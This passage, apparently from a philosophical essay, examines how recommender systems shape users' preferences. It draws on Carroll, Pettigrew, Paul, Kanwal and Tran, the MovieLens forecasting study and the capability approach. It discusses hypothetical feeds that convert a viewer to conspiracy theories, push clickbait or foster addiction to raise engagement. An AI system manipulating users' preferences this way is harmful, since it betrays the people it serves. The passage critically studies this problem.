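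This is because switching sets her back only once, while the gain keeps adding up. If changing a viewer's tastes loses 1,000 points of engagement and then brings in one extra point a day, the gain makes up for the loss in just under three years. A tiny permanent advantage can therefore justify a very large one-off loss. Bob can return to his old self, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the same arithmetic determines the outcome for him too. The theorem describes the best policy, which a real system may never find.

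A short horizon, the obvious remedy, can lead a recommender to choose clickbait. Suppose a reader scores ordinary stories at 5 and her first misleading headline at 8, after which she scores everything at 2. A myopic recommender, which considers only the next score, picks the headline. Over ten steps, starting with the headline gives a total of 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, while ordinary stories give 50. A recommender that plans over all ten steps will therefore leave clickbait until the last step, when there are no later scores to lower. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

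A longer horizon thus exposes the delayed harms of some kinds of influence, but it also gives a system time to carry out others and benefit from them. A platform that plans further ahead to get rid of clickbait might then benefit from making people addicted. Even for a single kind of influence, either lengthening or shortening the horizon may create an incentive to use it. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system benefits from changing the person only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

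It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a recommender plans. One that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016, appears myopic because it makes one choice at a time. But each prediction includes what people watched after that video, which depended on the recommender's later choices. Each time engineers retrain it on the results, its choices take better account of what follows. Carroll and colleagues show that repeated retraining leads to the same policy a long-horizon system would find, if the predictions are accurate enough. To learn a recommender's real horizon, an auditor would have to check what period its measure of success covers.

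### Choosing for a self who will want something else

Philosophers have mostly treated this problem as a question about how people should choose for themselves. The example of Derek above is adapted from a case by Derek Parfit, who wrote in 1984 that what he had most wanted when young was to be a poet. He had wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. When he was older and no longer had the desire, he asked whether his earlier desire still gave him a reason to write poems.

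Many philosophers think that preferences a person no longer holds should not count in her decisions. Pettigrew (2018) disagrees in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, and argues from the case of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight. Pettigrew compares her with Blandine, who spent years practising to become a musician, giving up time with her friends, and has suddenly come to care only about physics. Blandine now benefits from her earlier self's sacrifices, so she may give that self's wishes some weight too.

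If he is right, the real-time objective is flawed because it gives no weight to preferences the person has lost. But the argument doesn't show that designers should always defer to past preferences. A teenager who spent two years watching videos about a band has made no great sacrifice for it, so a music app can disregard that interest once it fades.

A different worry is that people may be unable to judge a change beforehand. L. A. Paul's 2014 book on transformative experience is about experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example. Paul's own example is becoming a vampire. In this scenario, your friends have all become vampires and say it is fabulous, but they also say a human can't understand what it is like. Paul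 (2019) asks how you could compare the two lives and choose the better one for you.

Like converted Bob's score of 100, the vampires' enthusiasm is sincere but comes from people the change has already altered. A designer can't easily solve this problem by asking users for permission. If Bob can't know what it would be like to believe, his agreement to a feed that might convert him would be poorly informed, and so would his refusal.

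However, few recommendations transform anybody. A person who wonders whether she would like opera can watch one and stop. Paul's problem is most serious when the change is large and hard to reverse, as it might be when a feed gradually draws someone into a political movement. The would-be vampire knows that she is choosing to change, but the user of a feed may make hundreds of small choices without any sense of what they add up to.

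Even someone who can foresee how her preferences will change has to decide how much her future ones matter. Pettigrew's answer is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and to take a weighted average of how they value each outcome:

value of an option = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Each U is the value that one self gives to the outcome of that option, and each α is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1.

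In his main example, Aneri has to choose between a job in conservation and one in the police. She values the conservation job at 5 and would still value it at 5 if she took it. She values the police job at 3 now, but would come to value it at 10 if she took it. If her present self has weight α, her future self has weight 1 − α, and her past selves have none, the police job is worth 3α + 10(1 − α). That is more than 5 if α is less than 5/7, so she should join the police unless she gives her present self more than about 71% of the weight.

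The same method works for Bob. Let w be the weight given to his original self. A feed of conspiracies is worth −100w + 100(1 − w), or 100 − 200w, and a feed without them, which leaves him unchanged, is worth 10. Converting him is therefore better only if w is less than 0.45. If a designer counts every day of his life equally, and he spends one day as his original self and nine as a believer, then w is 0.1 and converting him is worth 80. Equal weights therefore favour any change that lasts, much as long horizons do.

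Pettigrew does not require equal weights, partly because they could force people to act on values that feel alien to them. He suggests giving more weight to selves that share the present self's values, memories and beliefs, or that have made sacrifices that benefited it. On this view, converted Bob should get little weight, because he and original Bob disagree about so much. But Pettigrew thinks there are few rational limits on the weights, so two people in Aneri's position may choose differently without either making a mistake. That freedom is harder to justify when a company is choosing weights for its users than when someone is planning her own career.

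Carroll and colleagues point out that if the company revises the weights at each decision, its plans can be inconsistent even if the weights always look reasonable. Suppose a feed moves Bob towards conspiracy theories over a year. On any given day, tomorrow's Bob is almost the same as today's, so he gets nearly full weight, and the next small step looks acceptable. In January, Bob might have given his December self hardly any weight, but by December the company has replaced the January weights.

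All these averages also assume that the selves' scores are on the same scale. Pettigrew compares averaging scores on different scales to averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. He thinks a person can put her different selves' scores on a common scale. A company that has only Bob's clicks has much less information for doing this.

Pettigrew also accepts a kind of choice that Carroll and colleagues reject. He imagines a café with two menus, each a pill followed by a dessert. The first pill makes you love lemon sorbet, and dark chocolate ice cream even more, but you get the sorbet. The second makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and you get the ice cream. You will prefer ice cream to sorbet with either pill, yet he thinks you should obviously choose the first menu and enjoy your sorbet. The alarming alerts similarly raise a woman's scores while going against a preference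 she has in both moods. Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect that preference. Both judgements are plausible, perhaps because you choose your own pill, while the app changes the woman's mood without asking her.

### What legitimacy adds

Some readers will find these concerns excessive. Schools try to change what children care about, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Kanwal and Tran observe that many institutions treat this kind of shaping as part of their job. On this view, recommenders could be allowed to make changes that are plainly legitimate and forbidden to make any others.

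The examples of Diana and Bob show why the model can't capture this distinction. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the system should leave Bob alone. But Carroll and colleagues gave the two cases the same actions, transitions and scores, with tired Diana corresponding to original Bob and energetic Diana to converted Bob. Any rule based only on these must treat the cases alike, so the columns for Bob and Diana match in every row of the table above where the designer doesn't choose which preferences count. A designer can still choose energetic Diana's preferences in one case and original Bob's in the other, but a feed covers far too many subjects to do this by hand.

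One test is whether people approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues cite a proposal by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgment afterwards. Bob's conversion would pass this test, since he is delighted with his feed afterwards. In later work, Pettigrew requires approval both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues' unanimity rule extends this condition to whole policies. Bob's conversion fails Pettigrew's test, but so does nudging Diana, who objects while she is tired.

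Approval both before and after a change in preferences isn't necessary for the change to be legitimate either. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel. The novel would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and she would then wish she had never bothered. She approves only beforehand, yet there is nothing suspect about raising one's standards by writing a book. Similarly, a film service that taught a viewer to notice bad acting might leave her less satisfied with what she watches, but it would be odd to call that manipulation.

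Whether a changed preference should count seems to depend on how the change came about. If Bob is converted by careful reporting on a real cover-up, because the evidence is good, every score could be the same, yet most of the objection disappears. Similarly, if Diana hired her trainer and told it to ignore her complaints, a nudge is a service she asked for, whereas the same nudge from a phone she can't switch off would be an intrusion. Judging legitimacy therefore requires facts that the scores leave out, such as whether the material was true and whether the person had agreed to the influence or could refuse it.

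Kanwal and Tran propose several conditions of this sort, including that changes in preferences rest on sound beliefs, have the person's endorsement on reflection, and stay within limits that guard against manipulation. These conditions fit the cases better than any of the eight objectives, but they're much harder to measure than clicks. Reflective endorsement also has some of the same problem as the case of converted Bob, since a thorough conversion could change what he endorses on reflection.

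A richer model could include some of this. Carroll and colleagues allow an objective to depend on the whole history of an interaction, so a designer could subtract points for deception if the states recorded it. They also suggest letting people score the move from one set of preferences to another, which would count second-order preferences directly. But somebody would still have to define deception and decide how many points to subtract for it, and more data about what Bob likes would not determine either.

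We can rule out some preferences because they were formed illegitimately, but we still need a way to choose among the rest. Blandine gave up music for physics without anyone manipulating her, and she still has to decide how much her years of practice should count. If Alice went back to fast food entirely of her own accord, her assistant has to choose between two legitimate preferences, the earlier of which was an instruction to ignore the later one.

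## Attempts to keep preferences as the standard

Someone who thinks recommenders should satisfy preferences can defend that view against the examples of Alice's burger and Bob's conspiracy videos by replying that engineers have been counting the wrong preferences or measuring the right ones badly.

Any defence of preferences as the standard has to answer Khosrowi and Beck's (2026) criticism of the whole field in *Like It or Not*. The usual description of recommenders as finding "good items" implicitly justifies them on the grounds that they make people better off by satisfying their preferences. Khosrowi and Beck argue that this justification is defective because the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Most of its research relies on old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

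The legal scholar Roy Kreitner, in *Anti-preferences*, divides the problem into two gaps, one between choices and preferences and the other between preferences and welfare. Suppose a woman clicks on a headline about a celebrity's divorce. The first gap appears if she didn't want to read the story, and the second if she wanted to read it but it did her no good. Hausman and McPherson's *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009) gives two reasons to expect the second gap. False beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them, and some preferences, such as a wish that strangers abroad survive a flood, are not about the person's own good. Kreitner considers preference satisfaction a workable standard where both gaps can be bridged, and thinks it otherwise calls for at least extreme caution.

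### Counting only informed preferences

The oldest attempt addresses false beliefs. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of the preference theory. In the first, a person's welfare consists in satisfying her actual preferences. The second counts only her informed preferences, those she can form with accurate information and careful judgement. The third counts the preferences she would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers.

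Fumagalli defends the second version, which requires preferences to be reasonably informed and consistent. Someone who prefers jazz to folk, folk to rock and rock to jazz has no ranking that a music app could follow. But preferences need not be perfectly informed or consistent, and the amount of information required can depend on the person and the choice. A borrower comparing mortgages presumably needs more than a viewer picking a comedy. The third version is more demanding. If a woman knew everything, she would be so unlike her actual self that it is hard to see why her wishes then should determine what is good for her now.

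The informed-preference theory handles the case of the loan applicant well. She gave up on the loan after learning that it would require two years of evening work, and had wanted it only while she didn't know this. Her informed preference was to do without the loan both before and after she heard the advice, so the advice didn't change the preference that counts under the theory. The theory also explains what was wrong with the chatbot that talked investors into the worse of two index funds. It led them away from the choice they would have made with accurate information, however content they were with their purchase.

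A shift in taste is different because it need not involve a mistake. Take the listener whose app keeps offering true-crime podcasts until she likes them. Suppose that in January she knows all about these podcasts, including that she will come to love them, and still prefers her music programmes. By December she is just as well informed and prefers true crime. She is not mistaken in either month, and each of her rankings can be consistent. We could also require her preferences to be consistent over time, but then anyone who had ever lost interest in a band would fail the test. The theory therefore offers no way to choose between her two sets of informed preferences.

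Consulting a self who knows both lives from the inside does not give the third version a way to choose between them. To know what it is like to love true crime, that self must at some point have loved it. She then judges either with the changed taste, if she still loves it, or as someone who has tired of true crime, which the January listener had not. Fumagalli quotes the philosopher David Sobel's verdict that the search for a fully informed vantage point is misguided.

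Critics also object that deciding which information counts requires a value judgement. A film service could tell a viewer that most people who started a series regretted the time they spent on it, that a lobbying group paid for it, or that her favourite critic adored it. All three might be true, and each could change her choice. Fumagalli can answer that the right standard varies with the situation, but on a platform the company would be setting it. A company that infers what a viewer would want if she knew more, and then serves her that, can easily confuse her informed preferences with its own interests. It is safer to give her the information and ask her what she wants.

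### Asking people what they expect to like

There are good reasons to think that asking users what they would like is pointless. In one well-known psychology experiment, people predicted their enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's opinion of it than from a description, and recommenders use strangers' opinions on an enormous scale. But a viewer may know things that no database of ratings contains, such as that the trailer didn't interest her or that a friend with similar taste loved the film.

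Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested whether people or recommender systems better predict how people will rate films. From March 2023 to May 2024, the home page of the film site MovieLens asked members to guess how they would rate particular films they had not seen. Members made 26,020 guesses. For 551 of these, from 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, typically after about two months. Chen and colleagues compared the guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with those of recommenders they had trained on up to 33 million ratings. One of these, matrix factorisation, describes each member and each film by a list of numbers and predicts the rating from how well the two lists fit. Another uses the member's ratings of similar films. A third combines all the machine predictions with facts about the film and the member.

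| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Puts two films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The last column measures accuracy on pairs of films that the same member later rated differently, so random guessing would score 50%. Only 77 members had such pairs, and the trained recommenders are statistically indistinguishable from the person here. MovieLens is clearly worse, even though most of the films came from the hundred it had ranked highest for that member.

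To find out what people know that the machines don't, Chen and colleagues split a rating into parts:

rating = the film's general appeal + the member's generosity + the match between them + chance

Averages of past ratings reveal the first two parts. A person could forecast her rating well just by knowing that a film is popular and that she marks generously. But the guesses also correlated at 0.63 with what those averages left unexplained, compared with 0.47 for the best machine. Adding the guess to all the machine information reduced the squared error by 26%, while adding all the machine information to the guess and the person's stated certainty brought no detectable improvement.

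A platform can't get the same benefit from a questionnaire when someone joins, because summaries of a member's earlier guesses about other films added almost nothing. It has to ask about the specific film. This takes many prompts for each guess, since members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, and only about one in seven of those who saw a prompt ever gave a guess.

One weakness of the comparison is that people mostly watch what they expect to enjoy. Members later rated 10% of the films they had guessed at five stars but only 0.6% of those they had guessed at one. When the researchers reweighted the results to allow for this, members' guesses were still more accurate than the recommenders' predictions. This lead also did not depend on people rating films to match their own guesses. For 238 films, members had entered a rating, typically about four years before, and then told the site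 they had not seen the film. Their guesses still had a correlation of 0.67 with those old ratings. However, a half-forgotten viewing might have helped them, and the recommenders did as well or better on these mostly old and popular films. The trained recommenders also ranked films better than members did when the rating came at least 90 days after the guess, although this comparison included only 27 members.

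Asking people how much they would enjoy a film, then, considerably narrows Kreitner's first gap. It helps less with the listener whose taste changed. If the app asks her how much she would enjoy a new murder series, she correctly predicts two stars in January and five in December. Better forecasts of her enjoyment let the app track how her taste has changed, but they don't show whether the app should have changed it.

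### Asking which posts people want to see

Feeds are a harder case than films because people often look at posts they would rather not have seen. Milli and colleagues examined how far Twitter's engagement ranking departed from what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 users: the first ten that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Users saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The study did not randomly assign people to use one feed or the other over time, so it compares the feeds' contents and not their long-term effects.

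Overall, users liked the posts chosen by the ranking very slightly more than those in a plain list of recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the political posts it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that judged it by behaviour would have called it a success, even for political posts.

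Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each post 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring posts out of about twenty. Since they built the feed from people's approval, its popularity with the same people would prove nothing. The feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility between political sides than the engagement ranking. Almost all the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

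The tiny pool of posts, half of which an engagement formula had selected, may partly explain this. Readers might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if there had been more of them. But many people, when asked calmly, may want to read insults aimed at those they disagree with. John Harsanyi, whose principle of preference autonomy makes people's own wants the final test of what is good for them, proposed excluding spite and malice from the preferences that count. Fumagalli reports that others resist this because they see what is good for a person as a separate question from what is moral. A defender of preferences can therefore say that the insulting feed is good for its reader even though it is bad for everyone else.

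Milli and colleagues tried a variant that broke ties in favour of posts without hostility. It greatly reduced the number of posts attacking the other side that people saw, without showing them more posts from their own. The design seems sensible, but it adds a social aim to users' stated preferences and doesn't measure those preferences any better.

What people say they want may also reflect a feed's earlier influence on them, and the wording of the question can affect their answers. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. They conclude that measuring a preference is itself a way of influencing it.

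### Deferring to what people want to want

Suppose a man has always wished he liked opera, and a music app gradually gets him to like it. Any rule that penalises the app for changing his taste gets this case wrong. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that analysing causes cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so a designer has to find out which preferences people want to have.

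Someone who enjoys a film but wishes he didn't has a guilty pleasure. People can also have wishes about their future preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. People also care about how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes that come from their own learning and experience, and object when someone else changes their preferences without permission.

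Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that can predict how an item will affect a person's preferences should ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch. The recommender could also show her what it has inferred, for instance that she likes 1970s musicals, and let her say whether that is right.

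Second-order preferences can distinguish two cases that looked identical when we had only scores for each step. Diana, tired on the sofa, doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her, but she may well wish she felt like exercising. Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. If those are their second-order preferences, the trainer has a reason to nudge Diana, while the video service has no such reason to convert Bob.

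Asking for consent to each item would be hard. One podcast changes a listener's taste so little that nobody could predict the effect, and she would soon tire of being asked. The app could wait until the effects have added up and then ask whether she is happy with the change, but by then it would have changed the preferences she uses to judge. It would be better to record in advance which changes she would welcome. Alice did something like this when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, but the assistant still had to decide whether she could take the instruction back.

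### Can a feed shape second-order preferences?

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could get round their safeguard by changing second-order preferences first, but they think these are more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that too. They consider it an open question how easily a recommender could change second-order preferences. The experiments on MovieLens and X don't answer it, because they measured choices, beliefs and attitudes, not second-order preferences.

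Brown's theory of authenticity gives reasons to think this happens. In his theory, acting on the desires one endorses on reflection counts towards being authentic, and so does understanding oneself well enough to know or form those desires. People are not born with second-order desires, and others often prompt these desires. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents may begin to want a painter's life only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself working in law.

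A recommender can prompt people in the same way. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". The recommendations prompted her to consider the question, but she answered it herself. Brown thinks that in such cases a recommender can help people become who they are.

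His invented example of Farah, who was raised in a conservative Muslim family and now sees herself as a progressive, ends less happily. Her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women, and she concludes that she must still be behaving like one. She puts more effort into her progressive friendships and sees less of her relatives. But the platform may have chosen the posts because of the London neighbourhood she lives in. If so, she has changed what kind of person she tries to be, and sees less of her family, because of a wrong guess about an algorithm.

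Brown proposes that platforms explain their recommendations, and in particular what "similar" means in "users similar to you". Farah would not have made her mistake if the explanation had mentioned her neighbourhood. He would also give users more control, for example through feeds they could instruct in ordinary language, but he acknowledges that control can hinder discovery. If House had been able to specify exactly what she wanted to hear, she would probably never have asked for sapphic music. Brown suggests that platforms tell people which groups have tastes similar to theirs and ask whether they would like more of the same.

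Explanations help against mistaken inferences, but a feed can also change the second-order preferences of users who aren't mistaken about how it works. A woman who is content with her body and her meals might, after months of dieting videos, still enjoy her dinner but wish she didn't. A recommender that defers to her second-order preferences would then help her eat less. Appealing to her third-order preferences doesn't help, because the videos that gave her this wish could also make her proud of it.

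It is also not obvious that the second-order preference should take priority when the two conflict. Suppose a man is attracted to men and, because of how he was brought up, wishes he were not. A feed that followed this wish would hide material that might have helped him accept himself. Brown can answer that such a man lacks self-understanding, and that second-order desires should fit what would let this particular person flourish. That answer is convincing, but it judges his preferences by whether they help him flourish, so a defender who accepts it can no longer treat preferences as the final standard.

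### Judging how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran propose rules for how a system may influence what people want. In their framework, a system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only by means that satisfy five constraints. They express four of these constraints as formulas.

- **Inner coherence.** The system must limit the conflict it creates between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. The designer adds up the conflict over time and sets a maximum.
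- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went, judged by the preferences she has then.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs that influence her preferences must not be expected to grow.
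- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it must protect her ability to shape her own future.

The constraints make up for one another's weaknesses. Converted Bob is delighted with his feed, so it satisfies the second constraint. But if the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to him violates the fourth. Careful reporting on a real cover-up would pass, so the constraints can distinguish two cases that rules based on scores alone cannot.

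The true-crime listener is again the harder case. She loves her podcasts, so she endorses the outcome. She has acquired no false beliefs, and her new taste needn't conflict with her goals or values. The fifth constraint barely restricts the app as long as it is confident about what she likes. Only the limit on influence could count against the app, and whether it does depends on the numbers someone has put into the formula.

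That formula also has some strange consequences. At each step t, it measures the gap Δ(t) between the preferences she is expected to have with the system and with the baseline. The system must satisfy

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step,

where B is a budget for the whole period and δ is a maximum for any one step. Suppose we measure the listener's taste by the share of crime podcasts she would pick from a balanced menu, and set B at 100 percentage points. One app raises that share by 10 points in the first month and then leaves it there. Over twelve months this uses 12 × 10 = 120 points, which is over the budget. Another app raises it by one more point each month. This uses 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 points and is allowed, although she ends up 12 points from the baseline instead of 10.

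Because a lasting change counts again every month, even a harmless one will eventually exceed the budget. A fondness for opera that amounts to a single point would exceed it after a little over eight years. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, however quickly the gap opened. A limit on speed would have to compare each month's gap with the previous month's. These faults are easy to repair, and they present the formulas as a sketch. It would be harder to justify any particular value for B.

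Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the baseline and the measures of conflict and error for others to settle, and say that each choice involves a value judgement. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention works for preventing manipulation but is a poor guide where people's existing preferences are part of the problem, as in addiction or discrimination. To say which changes count as improvements, a designer needs some further view of what is good for people.

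### A theory of welfare for recommenders

Khosrowi and Beck want recommender research to say openly which preferences matter for welfare and why. Some engineers have begun to do this. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) observes that two people who visit the same places may feel very differently about the journey. A system that treats them the same could send one of them on a trip she won't find worth the travel. The paper defines a user's welfare as the net utility of an outing and has the recommender check its suggestions against that definition before making them. If a suggestion is likely to leave the user worse off, or its effect is uncertain, the system should suggest something safer or make no suggestion and let her choose.

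A defender of preferences has a good answer to Khosrowi and Beck for problems like this one. The informed-preference theory addresses the gap between preference and welfare by specifying which preferences make up a person's welfare, and questions like those on MovieLens address the gap between choice and preference. Together they suit decisions about trips, hiking boots and loans, where a person may lack information but her underlying aims don't change while she decides.

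The other two repairs deal with aims that change, and both draw on something besides preferences. Brown's account needs an idea of what makes a particular person flourish. Kanwal and Tran's system pursues well-being, which they define to include objective aspects of flourishing as well as the satisfaction of preferences. Preferences still matter a great deal on both views, but a person's good includes more than satisfying them.

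Kanwal and Tran's fifth constraint departs furthest from the preference standard. When a system cannot tell what someone wants, or her wants are unstable, they propose that it keep her options open instead of committing her to its best guess. They borrow the idea from research that measures how much control an agent has over what happens next, and extend it to her beliefs and tastes, which the system should avoid narrowing while it is unsure. An engineer could apply this constraint to the true-crime listener without choosing between her January and December preferences. The engineer would check whether she can still find her way back to the music, which is close to judging the app by her capabilities.

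## Judging recommendations by what people are able to do

The true-crime listener's freedom depends partly on whether she can still find her way back to music, whichever of the two she now prefers. In a 1979 lecture, Amartya Sen proposed assessing people's lives by what they are able to do, an idea now known as the capability approach. According to Robeyns's *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (2017), researchers have since applied it to poverty, public health, education and the design of technology. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien want to apply it to the advice people receive after an algorithm turns them down.

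### From resources to real freedom

A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being healthy or cycling to work. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. A woman who could easily cycle to work but takes the bus has the capability to cycle without the functioning.

Owning a bicycle isn't enough to give her this capability, because people differ in how much they can do with the same resource. Robeyns sorts the conditions that explain these differences, called conversion factors, into three groups. The woman may never have learned to ride (a personal factor), her community may disapprove of women on bicycles (a social factor), or the roads may be too dangerous (an environmental factor). Many of these conditions can change. Someone who cannot walk can get around far better in a town that provides wheelchairs, smooth pavements and accessible buses than in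 one that doesn't.

Sen expressed these ideas mathematically in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Economists from Mill to Samuelson did not examine the content of people's preferences, according to Understanding Society's *Sen on well being* (2011). Sen started instead from what people manage to do and be. The notation below follows Schokkaert's summary in *The capabilities approach*, where i stands for a person.

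| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xᵢ | The goods she has | A bicycle |
| c(xᵢ) | The useful characteristics of those goods, which are the same for everyone | It can carry a rider faster than walking |
| fᵢ | One way in which she can turn those characteristics into functionings | Riding to work |
| bᵢ | The functionings she achieves | Getting to work on time and keeping fit |
| vᵢ(bᵢ) | The value of those functionings | How good it is to be punctual and fit |
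| Fᵢ | All the ways of using goods that are open to her | Riding to work, riding for pleasure, taking the bus |
| Xᵢ | All the collections of goods she could obtain | A bicycle or a bus pass, but not both |
| Qᵢ(Xᵢ) | Her capability set | Every combination of functionings she could achieve |

What she achieves is

bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ))

and what she could achieve is

Qᵢ(Xᵢ) = { fᵢ(c(xᵢ)) : fᵢ ∈ Fᵢ and xᵢ ∈ Xᵢ }.

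Her capability set contains every combination of functionings she could achieve with the goods she could obtain and the ways she could use them. Suppose her neighbour has the same money but never learned to ride a bicycle. The neighbour could obtain the same goods, so X is the same for both women, and a bicycle has the same characteristics whoever owns it. But the neighbour's F contains no way of riding, so her capability set lacks every combination that includes cycling, a difference that comparing only their incomes would miss.

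The function v looks like the utility function that economists use to represent preferences, but Sen did not equate well-being with choice, happiness or the fulfilment of desires. People don't always choose with their own well-being in mind. Happiness and desire can also be misleading, since someone hungry and ill may have learned to be content with very little. Sen also thought that valuing a life takes reflection, while being happy or wanting something does not. He still counted happiness as one of the functionings in b.

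The difference between b and Q matters when two people achieve the same thing for different reasons. Schokkaert gives Sen's standard example of two equally undernourished people. One has no money for food, while the other is wealthy and is fasting for religious reasons. Sen describes what people achieve as their well-being and their real opportunities as their advantage. The man who is fasting has the greater advantage because he could eat whenever he liked.

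A capability set contains combinations of functionings, and a list of separate options can make a person seem freer than she is. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien observe that some people could become either a scientist or a rock musician but could seldom manage both. (They allow an exception for Brian May, the guitarist of Queen, who received a doctorate in astrophysics in 2007.)

### What makes advice good

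Sullivan and Verreault-Julien point out that computer scientists already describe recourse in terms that fit Sen's approach. Obtaining a decision from a model is a functioning, and being able to obtain one is a capability. On their account, good advice falls within the person's capability set, and advice outside it gives her no recourse, however closely it matches what she wants.

This explains why they care more about the freedom to realise a preference than about its satisfaction. A bank that aimed to satisfy the applicant's wish for a loan would succeed only if she got one, whereas a bank that aimed to give her the freedom to get a loan could succeed even if she considered a route open to her and decided against it. Robeyns argues more generally for promoting capabilities rather than achievements, because this lets people choose among different ways of living and does not force them into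 one.

Following Philip Pettit's analysis of what he calls option freedom, Robeyns holds that this freedom depends on what the options are and how easily the person can take them. An adviser can help someone by finding her better options or by choosing ones with fewer obstacles. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien think that existing recourse methods already aim to do one or the other. Causal models help to exclude options that a person cannot take, while methods that generate many suggestions give her more to choose from.

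They also propose comparing suggestions that a person could follow equally well by asking which would leave her with greater capabilities. More income, more education or better health generally lets people do more with their lives. Advice that improves one of these might therefore be better than advice that only secures the loan, although studying for a qualification could damage someone's health.

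This second proposal goes beyond what the applicant asked for. If she wants a loan by the spring and the bank steers her towards a degree because it would broaden her life, the bank is substituting its judgement for hers. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien are wary of systems that withhold options, so they could reasonably have the bank list the quicker route too and describe the likely results of both routes.

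### Two lists for the same applicant

In the earlier loan case, the advice was good by both the preference and capability standards, so the case gave little reason to choose between them. The two standards lead to different judgments in the following invented example.

Joan and Peter both work part-time and apply for the same loan. The bank requires 60 points, and each has 50. Any of three changes would be enough.

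| Route | Points added | New total | Joan | Peter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay $4,000 of debt | 10 | 60 | Open: 16 months at $250 a month | Open: 8 months at $500 a month |
| Earn a certificate at evening classes | 12 | 62 | Open: 2 years | Open: 2 years |
| Work full-time | 15 | 65 | Closed: she looks after her mother | Open |

The bank is considering two systems for advising people it has refused. System A lists all three routes, while system B lists only full-time work. Suppose Joan would stop wanting the loan after reading either list.

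Joan's new preference gives us no reason to favour A or B, because under both systems she doesn't want a loan and doesn't have one. Her original preference doesn't either, since both systems leave it unsatisfied. Counting only informed preferences doesn't help. With A, Joan knows all three routes and still decides against the loan, so B leads her to the same preference she would have had with full information.

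The capability standard favours A because it gives Joan two routes she could take, while B gives her none. After reading A's list, she can do everything she could do after reading B's, so her capability set under A contains the one under B. This makes the two easy to rank, but sets are much harder to compare when each includes something valuable that the other lacks.

A defender of preferences might reply that Joan could change her mind. If the roof started leaking next year, she might want the loan after all and be glad to have A's list. But this reply makes the value of the list depend on the chance that she will use it. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's position implies that A is better for her even if she never wants the loan again, because, like the man who is fasting, she has chosen to go without something she could have had.

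Some people will doubt that an option Joan never wants makes her life better. They could still prefer A by adopting Sen's distinction between well-being and advantage. On this view, both systems leave Joan with the same well-being, but A gives her more advantage. That may be enough for judging a bank, since a bank is more responsible for whether applicants get a fair chance at a loan than for how happy they are without one.

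Peter's case shows why checking the advice alone isn't enough. He could take the full-time job, so system B gives him recourse, but the same list gives Joan none. An auditor who checked only that the system gave every applicant a route that would reverse the decision would find nothing wrong. System A is better, but Peter still has three routes under it and could qualify in half the time by repaying his debt.

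The model in Parikh (2025), *A Model for the Capability Approach*, offers one way to measure such differences. It distinguishes the value of a person's present situation from V, the highest value she could reach by using her capabilities. If she gains a new way of changing her situation, her gain is

G = V with the new capability − V without it.

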